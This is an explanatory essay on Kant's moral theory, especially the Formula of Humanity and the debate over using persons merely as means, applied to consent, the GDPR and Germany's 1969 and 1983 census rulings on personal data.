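# Kant on autonomy and persons as ends, and what follows for control over personal data

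## Duty, autonomy and dignity in Kant's moral theory

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a German Enlightenment philosopher who held that moral requirements come from reason, and that every rational being therefore gives the moral law to itself. He concluded that persons have dignity, a worth above any price, and that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Philosophers, judges and policy writers have since applied these claims to the law and ethics of personal data, citing him on consent, privacy, the sale of data and automated decisions about people.

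The claims come mainly from two works. Kant wrote the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) to find and establish the supreme principle of morality (4:392). Twelve years later he published the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which applies the principle to particular duties and to law. Scholars cite both by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition of his works, so 4:392 is page 392 of volume 4.

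### Acting from duty

Kant begins with a belief he thinks everyone shares, that nothing is good without limitation except a good will (4:393). Courage and self-control are good in most people, but they make a villain more dangerous. To find out what a good will consists in, Kant looks at why people do the right thing. One of his examples is a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. This is honest, but it is also profitable in a busy market, and Kant concludes that the merchant acted for his own advantage and not from duty (4:397). Another is a kind man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy, but who still helps someone because he ought to. Kant writes that the man's help now has real moral worth for the first time (4:398).

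Many readers object that this ranks a cold benefactor above a warm one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the usual defence, which is that Kant wants duty to be reason enough for people if their sympathy runs out, not that he wants them to have no sympathy. Scholars still dispute whether that is all he meant. The merchant example is less controversial and probably more useful here. Like the merchant, a shopkeeper today who guards his customers' records only because a leak would ruin him does what he should, but his reason has no moral worth.

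On this view, an action's moral worth depends on its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, and not on its result (4:399–400). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of a maxim as doing some act in some type of circumstance in order to bring about some end. Because the end is part of the maxim, two people can do the same thing on different maxims. For example, one person might ask for a stranger's address to deliver a parcel, while another might ask for it to sell it on.

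### Imperatives and universal law

For Kant, an imperative is a command of reason to a will that may fail to follow it. Hypothetical imperatives prescribe the means to an end that someone has already willed, whether or not the end is good. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth as instructions (4:415). Anyone who gives up the end is no longer bound by the command. Kant treats even advice about happiness as hypothetical. Everyone wants to be happy, but wealth may bring envy and a long life may be a long misery. Since no one can say for certain what would make them happy, reason can only offer counsel (4:418). A categorical imperative applies regardless of what anyone wants (4:414).

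Kant then tries to derive the content of the categorical imperative from the concept of such an imperative. An unconditional command cannot depend on any particular aim, so it can require only that the maxim fit the form of a law that is valid for everyone (4:420–421). The result is the formula of universal law: act only on a maxim that you can also will to be a law for all. In a variant of the formula, the agent must imagine the maxim as a law of nature.

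The modern Kantians Onora O'Neill and John Rawls read Kant's formula of universal law as a procedure. The agent states a maxim, imagines a world in which everyone acts on it by natural necessity, and checks first whether the maxim still makes sense in that world, then whether they could rationally will to act on it there. A maxim of borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails the first check. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could get money by making one (4:422). A maxim of never helping others passes the first check but fails the second. A world without help is conceivable, and Kant even remarks that the human race might do better in it than among people who talk of benevolence and cheat when they can. But a person who may one day need help cannot rationally will such a world (4:423).

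Kant uses these two failures to distinguish two kinds of duty. A perfect duty allows no exceptions to suit one's inclinations. An imperfect duty requires someone to adopt an end, but leaves open how much and when to act for it. Kant also distinguishes duties to others from duties to oneself, and gives one example of each of the four resulting combinations (4:421–424).

| | To oneself | To others |
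|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | Not to kill oneself to escape a life that promises more ill than pleasure | Not to make a promise one does not mean to keep |
| **Imperfect** | To develop one's talents | To help others towards their happiness |

Kant's derivations are not equally convincing. He argues that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its faculties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unconvincing, since nobody has time to develop them all. A more modest and stronger argument is that people need some developed talents, their own and other people's, for any happiness they are likely to pursue.

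### Humanity, persons and things

Kant also argues for the same principle from value. The things people want have worth only because people want them. If all worth were of that kind, no command could hold unconditionally, so if there is a categorical imperative, there must be something whose worth does not depend on anyone's wanting it (4:428). Kant says that human beings, and all other rational beings, have this worth. He argues that each of us necessarily thinks of our own existence as an end in itself, and that everyone else does so on the same rational ground (4:429). He calls the step to other people a postulate and puts off the grounds for it until the last part of the book.

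Kant's division between persons and things follows from this. Things are beings without reason and have only relative worth, as means. Persons are ends in themselves, meaning that their nature limits what anyone may do to them in pursuit of any goal (4:428). The Formula of Humanity therefore requires one to use humanity, one's own and everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means" (4:429).

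"Humanity" here means the capacities to set ends, find means to them, and govern oneself by principles, not the human species. In a later book Kant reserves the word for setting and organising ends, and calls the capacity for moral law "personality" (6:26–28). Choosing a trade, a friend or a holiday is therefore an exercise of humanity even though no moral question arises, so the Formula of Humanity applies directly to ordinary choices.

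In Kant's formula, humanity is an end first in the sense that people must not act against it, which is the source of perfect duties. This differs from the usual sense of an end as something to bring about. Humanity is also something to further, by developing one's own capacities and helping others with their projects, and this is the source of imperfect duties. The formula forbids using people merely as means, so it allows ordinary uses such as a passenger's use of a taxi driver. Kantians disagree about what makes a use of someone mere use.

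Everyone who has this status has it equally. It does not rise with talent, and even the most vicious people keep it. But it depends on having the relevant capacities at all, and critics object that the theory therefore seems to leave out people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Some Kantians accept this and find other reasons to treat such people well, while others argue that respect for every human being is part of rational agency itself.

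Kant says that his formulas express the same law (4:436), and scholars have long disputed how literally to take this. In practice, though, he relies mostly on the Formula of Humanity. Allen Wood, Kant's translator, points out that of the sixteen ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, only the duty to help others rests on anything like the formula of universal law, while the other fifteen rest on humanity as an end in itself. Applied writers who start from the Formula of Humanity are therefore doing roughly what Kant did.

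### Autonomy, dignity and price

Kant thought that earlier moral philosophers had all seen that duty binds people to laws, but had failed because they looked for the source of those laws outside the will, in happiness, moral feeling, an ideal of perfection or the will of God (4:432–433). A person then needs some interest in obeying, so the command becomes conditional on wanting the reward. Kant argued instead that people are subject only to laws that come from their own reason and hold for everyone.

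Kant defines autonomy as "the property of the will through which it is a law to itself" (4:440). Its opposite is heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from some object it wants (4:441). In his example, "I ought not to lie, if I want to keep my good name" is heteronomous, while the moral principle is that I ought not to lie even if no disgrace would follow.

Autonomy can be compared to political freedom, a point on which Kant had learned from Rousseau. A free state has laws, but its citizens make them, whereas a colony's laws are imposed from outside. Similarly, an autonomous will is bound by a law it gives itself. Autonomy is therefore different from doing as one likes. Someone who follows every inclination is heteronomous in Kant's sense, because their rule of action comes from the objects of desire, however freely they seem to live. Most people now use "autonomy" to mean personal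 autonomy, which is running one's own life by one's own choices and values. Kant's readers disagree about whether, and how far, his idea supports this modern one.

Kant's proof that human beings have an autonomous will is the weakest part of his theory. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, he argues that a rational will has to act as if it were free, and that a free will must give itself a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not establish the categorical imperative, because a free will might simply follow rules for achieving its ends efficiently. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant instead took it as a "fact of reason" that the moral law binds us, and inferred autonomy from that. An argument about personal data can use Kant's principle that persons are ends in themselves without relying on his proof, but it will then persuade only people who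 already accept that principle.

If every rational being gives laws and is subject to them, one can imagine all of them joined under common laws, each treating the others as ends. Kant calls this the kingdom of ends, or realm of ends, and says it is only an ideal (4:433). To act morally is to act as a lawmaking member of it would. In the kingdom of ends, everything has either a price, which means something of equal value can replace it, or dignity, which means it has no equivalent (4:434–435). Kant distinguishes two kinds of price. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve needs, while wit and a lively imagination have an affective price because people enjoy them whether or not they need them. Keeping one's word and kindness from principle have an inner worth that nothing could replace.

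For Kant, much of what belongs to a person has a price, including labour. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity, and the ground of that dignity is autonomy (4:435–436). Interpreters disagree about what dignity is. Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that it is a status, not a kind of value. Kant does not list information about a person among the things that have a price or among those that have dignity.

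### Right and virtue

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant addresses what the law may enforce by dividing morality into a doctrine of right and a doctrine of virtue. He explains the division by motive in the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*. Juridical laws require an action and accept any motive for it, including fear of punishment, while ethical laws require that duty itself be the motive. An action that conforms to the law has legality, but it has morality only if its maxim conforms too. For example, keeping a contractual promise is a duty of right that a court can compel, and keeping it when nobody could compel it is also a proof of virtue.

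Even if courts could inspect motives, they could not enforce virtue. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, his introduction to the part on virtue, Kant argues that other people can force me to do something that serves their ends but cannot force me to make those ends my own. Adopting an end is a free act, so forcing someone to adopt one is a contradiction. A law on data could therefore compel a company's staff to delete a file, but not to care about the person it describes.

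Kant's concept of right covers only actions that affect other people, so it excludes duties to oneself. It also disregards people's aims, so a trade is judged by whether both parties freely agreed, whatever each wants from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* explains, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law (6:230). This principle rests on the one right that people have by birth, which Kant calls innate right and describes as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as everyone else can have the same (6:237). Force is compatible with that freedom when it stops someone from wrongly hindering another, because it then only hinders a hindrance to freedom. Kant did not think a state may impose its own idea of happiness on its citizens, since that would treat them as children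 (8:290–291).

Scholars disagree about how right relates to the rest of Kant's moral theory. Wood and Marcus Willaschek hold that it stands on its own rather than deriving from the categorical imperative, while Paul Guyer and others reply that it is part of the same system. If Wood is correct, a legal argument from innate right cannot draw support from the Formula of Humanity. Flikschuh, in *Innate right in Kant*, objects to the influential reading of innate right as a basic right to free choice because she thinks it confuses Kant's external freedom with the liberal idea of being left alone.

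### Personal data and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 4 defines personal data as information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and calls that person the data subject. A name counts, and so does a phone's location or an online identifier if it can be traced to someone. Processing covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collecting it to erasing it. The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens.

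Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs at least one of six legal grounds to process personal data. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The others are a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and "legitimate interests" that the data subject's own interests and rights do not outweigh. People therefore have no general veto over data about them, but they have rights to see and correct the data and, in some circumstances, to have them erased or object to their use. The GDPR also restricts important decisions that rest on automated processing alone. These rights belong to any living human being, including infants and people in a coma, and claiming them does not require a capacity for moral reasoning.

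In Kant's terms, a record is a thing, because it has no will and sets no ends. A Kantian argument about data must therefore connect the data to a person, and the theory offers several ways to do this. Someone may have obtained the data by deceit or pressure, or may use them to gain power over the data subject's choices. The data subject may have failed in a duty to the humanity in their own person. Consent looks like the most natural connection. In *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, Guyer (2004) takes freedom to be Kant's ultimate source of value, and locates freedom between people in the possibility of freely consenting to what others do.

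Innate right is harder to apply to personal data than it looks. *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2025) describes Kant's theory of right as being about persons with bodies who share a finite surface and cannot avoid dealing with one another. Data allow people to deal with someone they never meet. If a stranger copies a file and the data subject never finds out, the data subject still has every outward choice they had before. A Kantian who thinks the copying was wrong has to say which principle it broke, and autonomy in the sense of 4:440 is not an obvious candidate.

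## The false promise: what it is to use a person merely as a means

The Formula of Humanity is a better candidate, because someone can use people merely as means without their noticing, as when a doctor secretly experiments on patients. Kant's own example is the false promise to repay a loan. He had already rejected it under the Formula of Universal Law, but after stating the Formula of Humanity he gives a different reason, that the borrower wants to use the lender merely as a means (4:429–430).

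Kant explains that the lender "cannot possibly consent to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot himself "contain the end of this action". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes, much of the modern debate about using people comes from this passage. Kant does not say what kind of consent he means, what the lender would have to consent to, or how consenting relates to containing an end.

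### Containing the end

Two people share an end when both are trying to bring it about. The lender and the borrower may well share some end, such as a cure for cancer that the money will help fund. But the lender does not share the borrower's more immediate end of getting the money and never repaying it. Thomas Hill, an American Kantian, suggests that sharing it is logically impossible, since someone who wants never to be repaid is making a gift, not a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a test of logical impossibility might not condemn a mugger, because his victim could conceivably have wanted him to have her $100 anyway. Alternatively, the test could be whether sharing the end is irrational, as it might be for a lender who needs the money back to pay his rent. But that test would condemn both finalists in a tennis tournament, since each uses the other in order to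 win and neither can rationally will the other's victory.

Formosa (2014), in *Dignity and Respect*, avoids the problem by asking whether both people can intend the same action, whatever each hopes to gain from it. Chess players both want a game under the usual rules, although each wants to win. The lender intends a loan under the usual rules of promising and the borrower does not, so they do not intend the same action. Kant's two phrases then state the same test, because agreeing to an action means making it one's end that the action take place. Formosa's textual argument for this is thin, since he says only that Kant would have mentioned it if he had meant two separate tests. But his reading gives the right result for both the loan and the tennis match.

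### Actual, rational and possible consent

Most of the debate has been about the phrase "merely as a means". Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, sets out four rival readings of it, and four cases show how they differ. One is the false promise. In another, a passer-by gives CPR to a jogger who has collapsed, unconscious and not breathing. The jogger cannot consent and has left no instructions. In a third, a surgeon kills a healthy man for his organs, without asking him, to save five patients.

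In the last case, which is Kleingeld's own, a dictator who is exterminating an ethnic group picks some of its members for dangerous medical experiments that could benefit the rest of humanity. One of them, a convinced utilitarian, genuinely agrees because he thinks the benefits to others far outweigh his agony. The dictator never cared whether anyone agreed, and she laughs when she hears that he does. Most people would want an account on which the borrower, the surgeon and the dictator act wrongly and the passer-by does not.

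On the simplest reading, you use people merely as means if you use them without their actual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Nozick and Thomas Scanlon for proposals of this kind. This reading fits the false promise, since the lender agreed to a loan and not to what the borrower was really doing. Its critics say that the passer-by would then also be using the jogger merely as a means, because the jogger has not agreed to anything. The reading also implies that the one victim who agrees is not used merely as a means, although the dictator treats him exactly as she treats the others and for the same reason.

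Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, read Kant as asking whether the person could *rationally* consent, meaning whether they would have sufficient reasons to agree if they knew all the relevant facts and had the power to refuse. Those reasons can include the good of strangers. The jogger has sufficient reason to agree to CPR, so on this reading the passer-by does not use the jogger merely as a means. But the surgeon's victim arguably has sufficient reason to agree too, since five people would live. If so, the surgeon might not be using him merely as a means, even if he begs for his life. Parfit drew the same conclusion about killing one man to stop a runaway trolley from hitting five, and counted it against Kant's principle.

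Kleingeld replies that the principle is not Kant's. Kant never excuses a theft or a false promise on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed to it, and the words "cannot possibly" leave open which kind of impossibility he meant. Other rational-consent readings stay closer to Kant. Lina Papadaki ties rational consent to the end of respecting humanity, which rules out Parfit's counting of lives. But Kahn (2022), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, objects that her account is circular, because the ban on using people merely as means was supposed to help explain respect for humanity.

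Christine Korsgaard, another American Kantian, takes "cannot possibly" literally, to mean that the action itself makes consent impossible. A lender who sees through a false promise cannot accept it as a promise and can at most pretend to. Kleingeld objects that this reading does not cover the surgeon, because he would be doing the same thing if a radical altruist agreed to give up his organs. However, in a passage that Kahn quotes, Korsgaard says that forceful and coercive actions also give their victims no opportunity to consent. On her reading, it seems to matter whether we describe the surgeon as using a man's organs to save five or as taking them by force.

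O'Neill and Hill ask whether the other person could agree to the agent's *maxim*. The lender cannot agree to a maxim of deceiving him. But a drowning man cannot agree to a maxim of never helping anyone either, so this reading implies that a bystander who lets him drown is using him merely as a means. The bystander is not using him at all, and Kant himself puts the refusal to help in a different class (4:430).

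O'Neill also has a more practical test, on which people can consent to an action only if they could stop or change it by refusing. By this test the surgeon acts wrongly, but so do the passer-by and any police officer who arrests a suspect against his will. Fahmy (2022) rejects the test on these grounds in *Never Merely as a Means*, citing Japa Pallikkathayil's point that Kant allows force in self-defence, in enforcing the law and in punishing criminals.

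Formosa combines actual and rational consent. He thinks one normally needs a person's actual consent, with three exceptions. Some people cannot give or refuse it, like the jogger. Some are rationally required to accept the action, like a criminal under lawful arrest. Others are rationally forbidden to accept it, like a person who agrees to be a slave, so their consent authorises nothing. He clears the passer-by because the jogger has a duty to herself to preserve her rational capacities. Fahmy objects that the same duty would justify forcing treatment on conscious people who refuse it. Formosa accepts something close to this, since he says one may stop a woman whose depression will soon lift from jumping off a bridge.

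### Consent as a limit on the agent

Kleingeld keeps actual consent but looks for it in a different place. On her account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if and only if:

1. the agent uses the person as a means to the agent's own ends,
2. the agent does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's consent, and
3. "consent" here means genuine actual consent to serving the agent's end in that particular way.

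Condition 1 is narrower than it sounds. Kant's verb in the Formula of Humanity means "use", but two influential English translators, H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, wrote "treat", and we can treat people in many ways without using them. Kleingeld holds that whether someone is using a person depends on their own reasoning. For example, a woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on what she thinks is a large bag but is actually a man in a drunken coma. An onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat, but in her own reasoning she is using a bag. Similarly, the passer-by's end is to save the jogger and her means is CPR, so on this account she does not use the jogger.

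Under condition 2, the dictator uses the utilitarian merely as a means, because she would have used him whatever he said. If, for her own amusement, she took only victims who agreed, she would still use them merely as means, because on another day she might pick those who protest the loudest. Someone who holds the condition as a moral principle has to accept a refusal, and must then find another means, wait, or give up the end unless morality requires that end. The condition need not appear in the wording of every maxim, since it is a general limit on how the agent reasons about using people.

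For condition 3, Kleingeld relies partly on the order of Kant's sentences. Kant first says that the lender does not contain the borrower's end, and then explains that the lender cannot. She takes the fault to be the missing consent, and the impossibility to explain why it is missing. She also cites a student's transcript of the lectures on natural law that Kant gave while he was writing the *Groundwork*. According to the transcript, Kant said that a servant under contract must also be an end and not merely a means, and therefore "must also will it" (27:1319). The servant example also counts against O'Neill and Hill. Someone looking for work may fully approve of an employer's maxim of offering fair terms and still prefer another job, and the employer may not use their labour just because they approve of the maxim.

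Kant did not apply his principle to everyone. Kleingeld (2024) notes in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* that when he wrote the *Groundwork*, he defended the enslavement of Indigenous Americans and sub-Saharan Africans. She thinks he gave up his belief in a racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s.

### Genuine consent

Consent is genuine only if the person is competent and mature enough to give it and understands what they are agreeing to, including the end they will serve, how the agent plans to use them, and what this will require of them. Agreement that comes from deceit, misinformation, misunderstanding or manipulation does not count. Kleingeld would also exclude agreement under the pressure of dire need. She argues that sweatshop workers have not genuinely consented when the owner sets wages low because he knows they have no other way to live, although she admits that this is debatable.

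Consent also has moral limits. Since people may not use themselves merely as means, they should not agree to slavery, and nobody should ask them to. But even if someone ought to agree, acting without their consent still uses them merely as a means. Tricking an egoist into giving to a good cause therefore violates Kant's formula.

Kleingeld does not settle how detailed the information must be, whether consent must always be explicit, or whether consent to a general policy covers each later use under it. All three questions matter for consent to the processing of personal data.

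Irina Schumski, one of the critics Kleingeld replies to, asks whether it is enough for an agent to believe that the other person has consented. Kleingeld says it is, as long as the agent is not to blame if the belief is false. She imagines a careful researcher who gets a volunteer's signed consent form, not knowing that the volunteer's identical twin signed it as a trick. The researcher has not used the volunteer merely as a means. But a man who presses a woman into saying yes and ignores her visible discomfort has used her merely as a means, because he ought to have known better.

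### The hero, the thief and the coats

Suppose that the man who resuscitates the jogger would happily have let her die, and saves her only because he wants to be famous. He is using her without her consent, and Kleingeld accepts that he uses her merely as a means. This seems to imply, absurdly, that he should not have saved her. She responds by separating the action from the maxim, as Kant does with the merchant who charges fair prices out of self-interest. The hero's maxim is wrong, but duty requires him to give CPR. In the later paper, Kleingeld says that an action itself is wrong when nobody could do it without using someone merely as a means. This is true of taking a man's organs without asking him, but not of giving CPR. She also says that the hero may not post pictures of the unconscious jogger with his hands on her chest, because there is no reason to presume that she would agree.

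Fahmy thinks the ordinary passer-by is a problem for Kleingeld as well. The passer-by needs the jogger's body to achieve her end, and Kleingeld says elsewhere that using someone's body is using the person. In her reply, Kleingeld adds that rescuers may presume consent unless they have evidence against it, since people who suddenly collapse generally want to go on living. This is sensible for joggers, but presumed consent is not actual consent, so allowing it seems to loosen condition 3. Kleingeld also does not say in which other cases consent may be presumed.

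Fahmy also describes a thief who takes a shopping bag from an unlocked car without thinking about the owner at all. Yet Kant counts attacks on property as using people merely as means (4:430). Kleingeld answers that using what belongs to me for your own purposes is using me, whether it is my bag or my kidney. This explains theft, but it does not settle whether using data about me is using me, which depends on how the data are connected to me.

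Pallikkathayil gives an example that is harder to answer. Before going out, you look through the window to see whether people in the street are wearing coats. You are using them as a means to deciding what to wear, without their consent and without making your use conditional on it, so on Kleingeld's account you seem to be using them merely as means. Yet almost nobody would call this wrong. Kleingeld's reply to her critics covers the examples of the jogger and the thief but not this one. I expect any account based on actual consent to have trouble with it. This objection matters most for personal data, because the person at the window uses other people only as a source of information.

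### Duties that consent can and cannot waive

Fahmy concludes that consent does not always settle whether someone is used merely as a means. She borrows the legal theorist Victor Tadros's distinction between consent-sensitive and consent-insensitive duties. If a duty is consent-sensitive, the person we owe it to can release us from it by consenting, as with the duties not to take someone's property or operate on them. A consent-insensitive duty holds whatever the person says. On her account, one person uses another merely as a means if and only if they use the other as a means and, in doing so, violate a duty of either kind that they owe to the other.

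Fahmy derives the duties that consent cannot waive from duties to oneself. She argues that people may not destroy the capacities that give them dignity, or deny their equal standing with others, for the sake of an optional end. If I may not do this to myself, my agreement cannot entitle you to do it to me. The two duties she derives are not to kill people for one's own ends and not to degrade them. She leaves room for some assisted dying, for instance where a terminally ill patient is about to lose these capacities altogether.

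In this table, "yes" means that the agent uses the person merely as a means. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from the definition but is not stated by these writers.

| Reading | False promise | Jogger | Surgeon | Dictator's willing victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare actual consent | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No |
| Possible rational consent (Parfit) | Usually* | No* | Perhaps not | Perhaps not* |
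| Possible consent to the action (Korsgaard) | Yes | No* | Depends on the description | Depends on the description* |
| Possible consent to the maxim (O'Neill, Hill) | Yes | No* | Depends on the maxim* | Depends on the maxim* |
| Power to refuse (O'Neill) | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| Actual consent with exceptions (Formosa) | Yes | No | Yes* | Depends on his duties to himself* |
| Consent as a limit on the agent (Kleingeld) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
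| Duty-based (Fahmy) | Yes | No | Yes* | Yes, if the experiments would kill him* |

Kleingeld and Fahmy both come close to the verdicts most people want, but they disagree about why the dictator is in the wrong. Fahmy asks what would follow if the dictator did make her choice of victims depend on their consent. Kleingeld answers a similar question from another critic, Claudia Blöser, by saying that anyone who held this condition on principle would not be a genocidal dictator. This is true, but a decent researcher might hold it on principle and still run a lethal experiment on willing volunteers. Kleingeld could say that the researcher is wrong to ask them, but she could not easily say that he uses them merely as means. Fahmy thinks an account of wrongful use should cover this case.

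The duty-based account also handles the example of the coats. You violate no duty to people in the street by glancing at them, unless they have some claim to privacy there, and Fahmy says we would then have to ask whether they do. But on this account we must know what we owe people before we can tell whether we are using them merely as means, so we can no longer derive those duties from the ban. Pallikkathayil goes further and makes the answer depend partly on politics. *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks* summarises her as arguing that people's rights are indeterminate and unenforceable until there is a state.

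For personal data, I think the duty-based account is more plausible but less useful. A company asking whether it may use someone's records learns from this account only that it must not violate any duty it owes that person.

### Doubts about the ban itself

Wood thinks that people make "far too much" of the phrase "merely as a means". In his view, it adds nothing to the Formula of Humanity's demand to treat people as ends. Kleingeld replies that Kant sorts his four examples into two pairs. The suicide and the false promiser use humanity merely as a means, while the man who neglects his talents and the man who refuses to help only fail to promote it. All four fail to treat humanity as an end, so if Wood were right there would be no reason for the division. Kant also uses the ban on treating people merely as means to identify particular duties in his later works. This seems to me a good answer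 to the question of what Kant meant.

Samuel Kerstein disagrees with Kant. He thinks there is always a strong moral reason not to use people merely as means, but that other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of using one person, who has no chance to refuse, to save a million from nuclear destruction. As Kleingeld says, this is a large departure from a principle that allows no exceptions. She doesn't address whether it is also an improvement. If using someone's medical records counts as using the person, Kerstein, unlike Kant, could allow a health agency to use the records without asking in a bad enough epidemic.

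Kahn denies that Kant was talking about consent. Translators render Kant's verb *einstimmen* as "consent" or "agree", but Kahn thinks it is closer to "align" or "attune". He lists twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives, and finds that "consent" would be strained or nonsensical in sixteen of them. Kant writes, for example, of happiness in *Einstimmung* with morality, and happiness cannot consent to anything. Kahn adds that Kant thought unmarried couples who have sex use each other merely as means, however willing they are. He offers no test in place of consent. He says that judging whether an action uses someone merely as a means depends on the agent's intentions and the culture around them.

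The point about the German word weakens any reading that rests mainly on that one sentence. It does not affect the remark that a servant "must also will it", where Kant uses the ordinary verb for willing. Kant's view of sex is harder for Kleingeld to explain, since two lovers can each, on principle, act only if the other consents. That view suggests that Kant did not think consent was enough, even if he thought it was usually necessary.

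### Treating a person as an end

The Formula of Humanity also requires us to further humanity, or "harmonize with" it as an end (4:430). Formosa takes this to mean, toward other people, that we make their ends our own and so help them achieve what they have chosen rather than what we think would make them happy. People can't get many of the things they want without help, and it is easier for us to think our ends worth pursuing when others take them seriously. This imperfect duty gives us latitude, but as Kleingeld points out, it does not leave open whether to care about helping at all.

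We can also wrong people without using them or failing to help them. Kant lists arrogance, defamation and ridicule (6:465–468). Kleingeld puts humiliation and contempt outside the ban on mere use, while Fahmy thinks that someone who ridicules another person to distract attention from his own faults is using that person. In *Blind Spots in the Formula of Humanity*, Mieth and Rosenthal (2022) argue that philosophers have focused too much on treating people merely as means, and that there are other ways to fail to treat someone as an end.

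*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects that, on Kleingeld's narrow sense of "use", we would owe nothing under the formula to a stranger in need. Kant's sentence has only one verb, so if the ban covers only people whom we use, the command to treat people as ends should cover only them as well. Kleingeld responds to a similar question from Martin Sticker by pointing to Kant's examples. Neglecting one's talents and refusing to help are not cases of use, and Kant says that they fail to promote humanity and harmonise with it. The grammar supports the objection, but Kant clearly meant the formula to cover these examples, which support Kleingeld's reading.

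Another of her critics, Oliver Sensen, raises the case of a mine whose chemical waste poisons a neighbour's well. Kleingeld says that we cannot tell from the harm alone what kind of wrong this is. If the mine's owner knowingly used the neighbour's land as a convenient dump, he used her merely as a means. If he did not care where the waste went, he failed to treat her as an end. Kleingeld does not discuss data, but the same distinction would apply to a clinic. If it secretly sells its patients' files, it may be using the patients merely as means. If it leaves the files on an open server because nobody cared enough to protect them, it is not using the patients at all, but it has violated the duty to treat them as ends.

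## The German census cases of 1969 and 1983

A clinic can ask its patients before using their files, but a state that runs a compulsory survey collects people's data without their permission and fines those who refuse to answer. On Kleingeld's account this looks like using people merely as means, since their refusal makes no difference to what the state does. In two well-known cases about such surveys, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that dignity limits what the state may find out about people. It also said that the state may not treat a person as a "mere object", which sounds like Kant, but it allowed both surveys to go ahead.

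### The holiday questions

In the early 1960s, officials in Bavaria asked a woman to answer the 60 questions of the microcensus, a compulsory survey of one per cent of the West German population. Among other things, she had to say who in her household had gone on holiday for five days or more, where and how they had travelled, and where they had stayed, such as with relatives, at a campsite or in a sanatorium. She refused to answer, and the district office in Fürstenfeldbruck fined her 100 marks. She challenged the fine in the local court, which thought the holiday questions were unconstitutional and referred them to the Constitutional Court in 1963.

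The Federal Constitutional Court answered almost six years later, in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969*. The Court started from Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. It said that treating a person as a mere object of the state violates their dignity, and that the state would do this if it forced people to let it register and catalogue their entire personality, even for anonymous statistics. The English translation describes this as treating people as a "commodity", which suggests something for sale, but the Court's German word is *Sache*, a thing, which is also Kant's word for whatever is not a person (4:428).

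The Court then upheld the questions. It reasoned that citizens belong to a community and have to put up with surveys that their government needs for planning. A survey may threaten dignity if it reaches into the part of life that is secret by nature, but usually not if it covers only how people behave in the outside world and officials make the answers anonymous. Holiday trips are outward behaviour. The Court did not think compulsion excessive, because the government wanted to know how important tourism was and what transport people used, and a few refusals could have spoiled the sample.

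This reasoning protects a private region of life, whatever the person wants. It gives people no say over facts outside that region.

### The right to informational self-determination

In 1982 West Germany passed a law for a full census. Everyone would have to state their name, address, religious affiliation, main source of income, job and means of travel to work, among other things, and tenants would also have to state their rent. The Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* that even law-abiding people were worried, because only experts understood what computers could do with the answers. Thirty people brought the complaints that the Court decided.

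Article 2(1) of the Basic Law guarantees the free development of one's personality, and the Court had already read it together with Article 1(1) as a general right of personality. The Basic Law did not mention personal data, but the Court's earlier decisions implied that people may, in principle, decide what to disclose about their own lives. In 1983 the Court asked what this required once the state had computers. Clerks used to compile records by hand, but a computer could store them indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into "partial or practically complete personality profiles", and the people described could not sufficiently control the accuracy or use of these profiles.

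The Court argued that this endangers freedom even if nobody misuses a profile. People who cannot tell what others know about them cannot plan and decide freely. If they fear that someone will record and keep any unusual behaviour, they will try not to stand out, and may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' initiative. This also harms democracy, which needs citizens who take part. The Court cited no evidence that people behave like this, but the prediction is plausible.

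In 1983, the Federal Constitutional Court concluded that the free development of personality now requires protection against the unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of personal data. Individuals therefore have the authority, in principle, to decide whether data about them is disclosed and how it is used. The Court called this the right to informational self-determination.

The right holds only "in principle". The Court said that nobody has absolute control over "their" data (the quotation marks are the Court's). People develop their personalities among others, and information about a person also depicts social reality, so it does not belong to that person alone. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest if a clear statute authorises the restriction, the restriction is proportionate, and there are procedures to protect people.

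The Court also gave up the idea that some facts are harmless in themselves. A fact's significance depends on how someone can use it and combine it with others, so no data are insignificant under automatic processing. After 1983, a court could no longer uphold the holiday questions just because a camping trip is not a secret.

### What the Court upheld and what it struck down

When the state demands data for administration, such as taxing people or paying benefits, the law must fix the purpose in advance and officials may use the data only for that purpose. Statistics cannot work this way, because nobody knows beforehand which questions the figures will be used to answer. The Court therefore allowed open-ended use of statistics, but required confidentiality, early anonymisation and the deletion of identifying details. Otherwise, it said, automatic processing could reduce the individual to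 a "mere information object".

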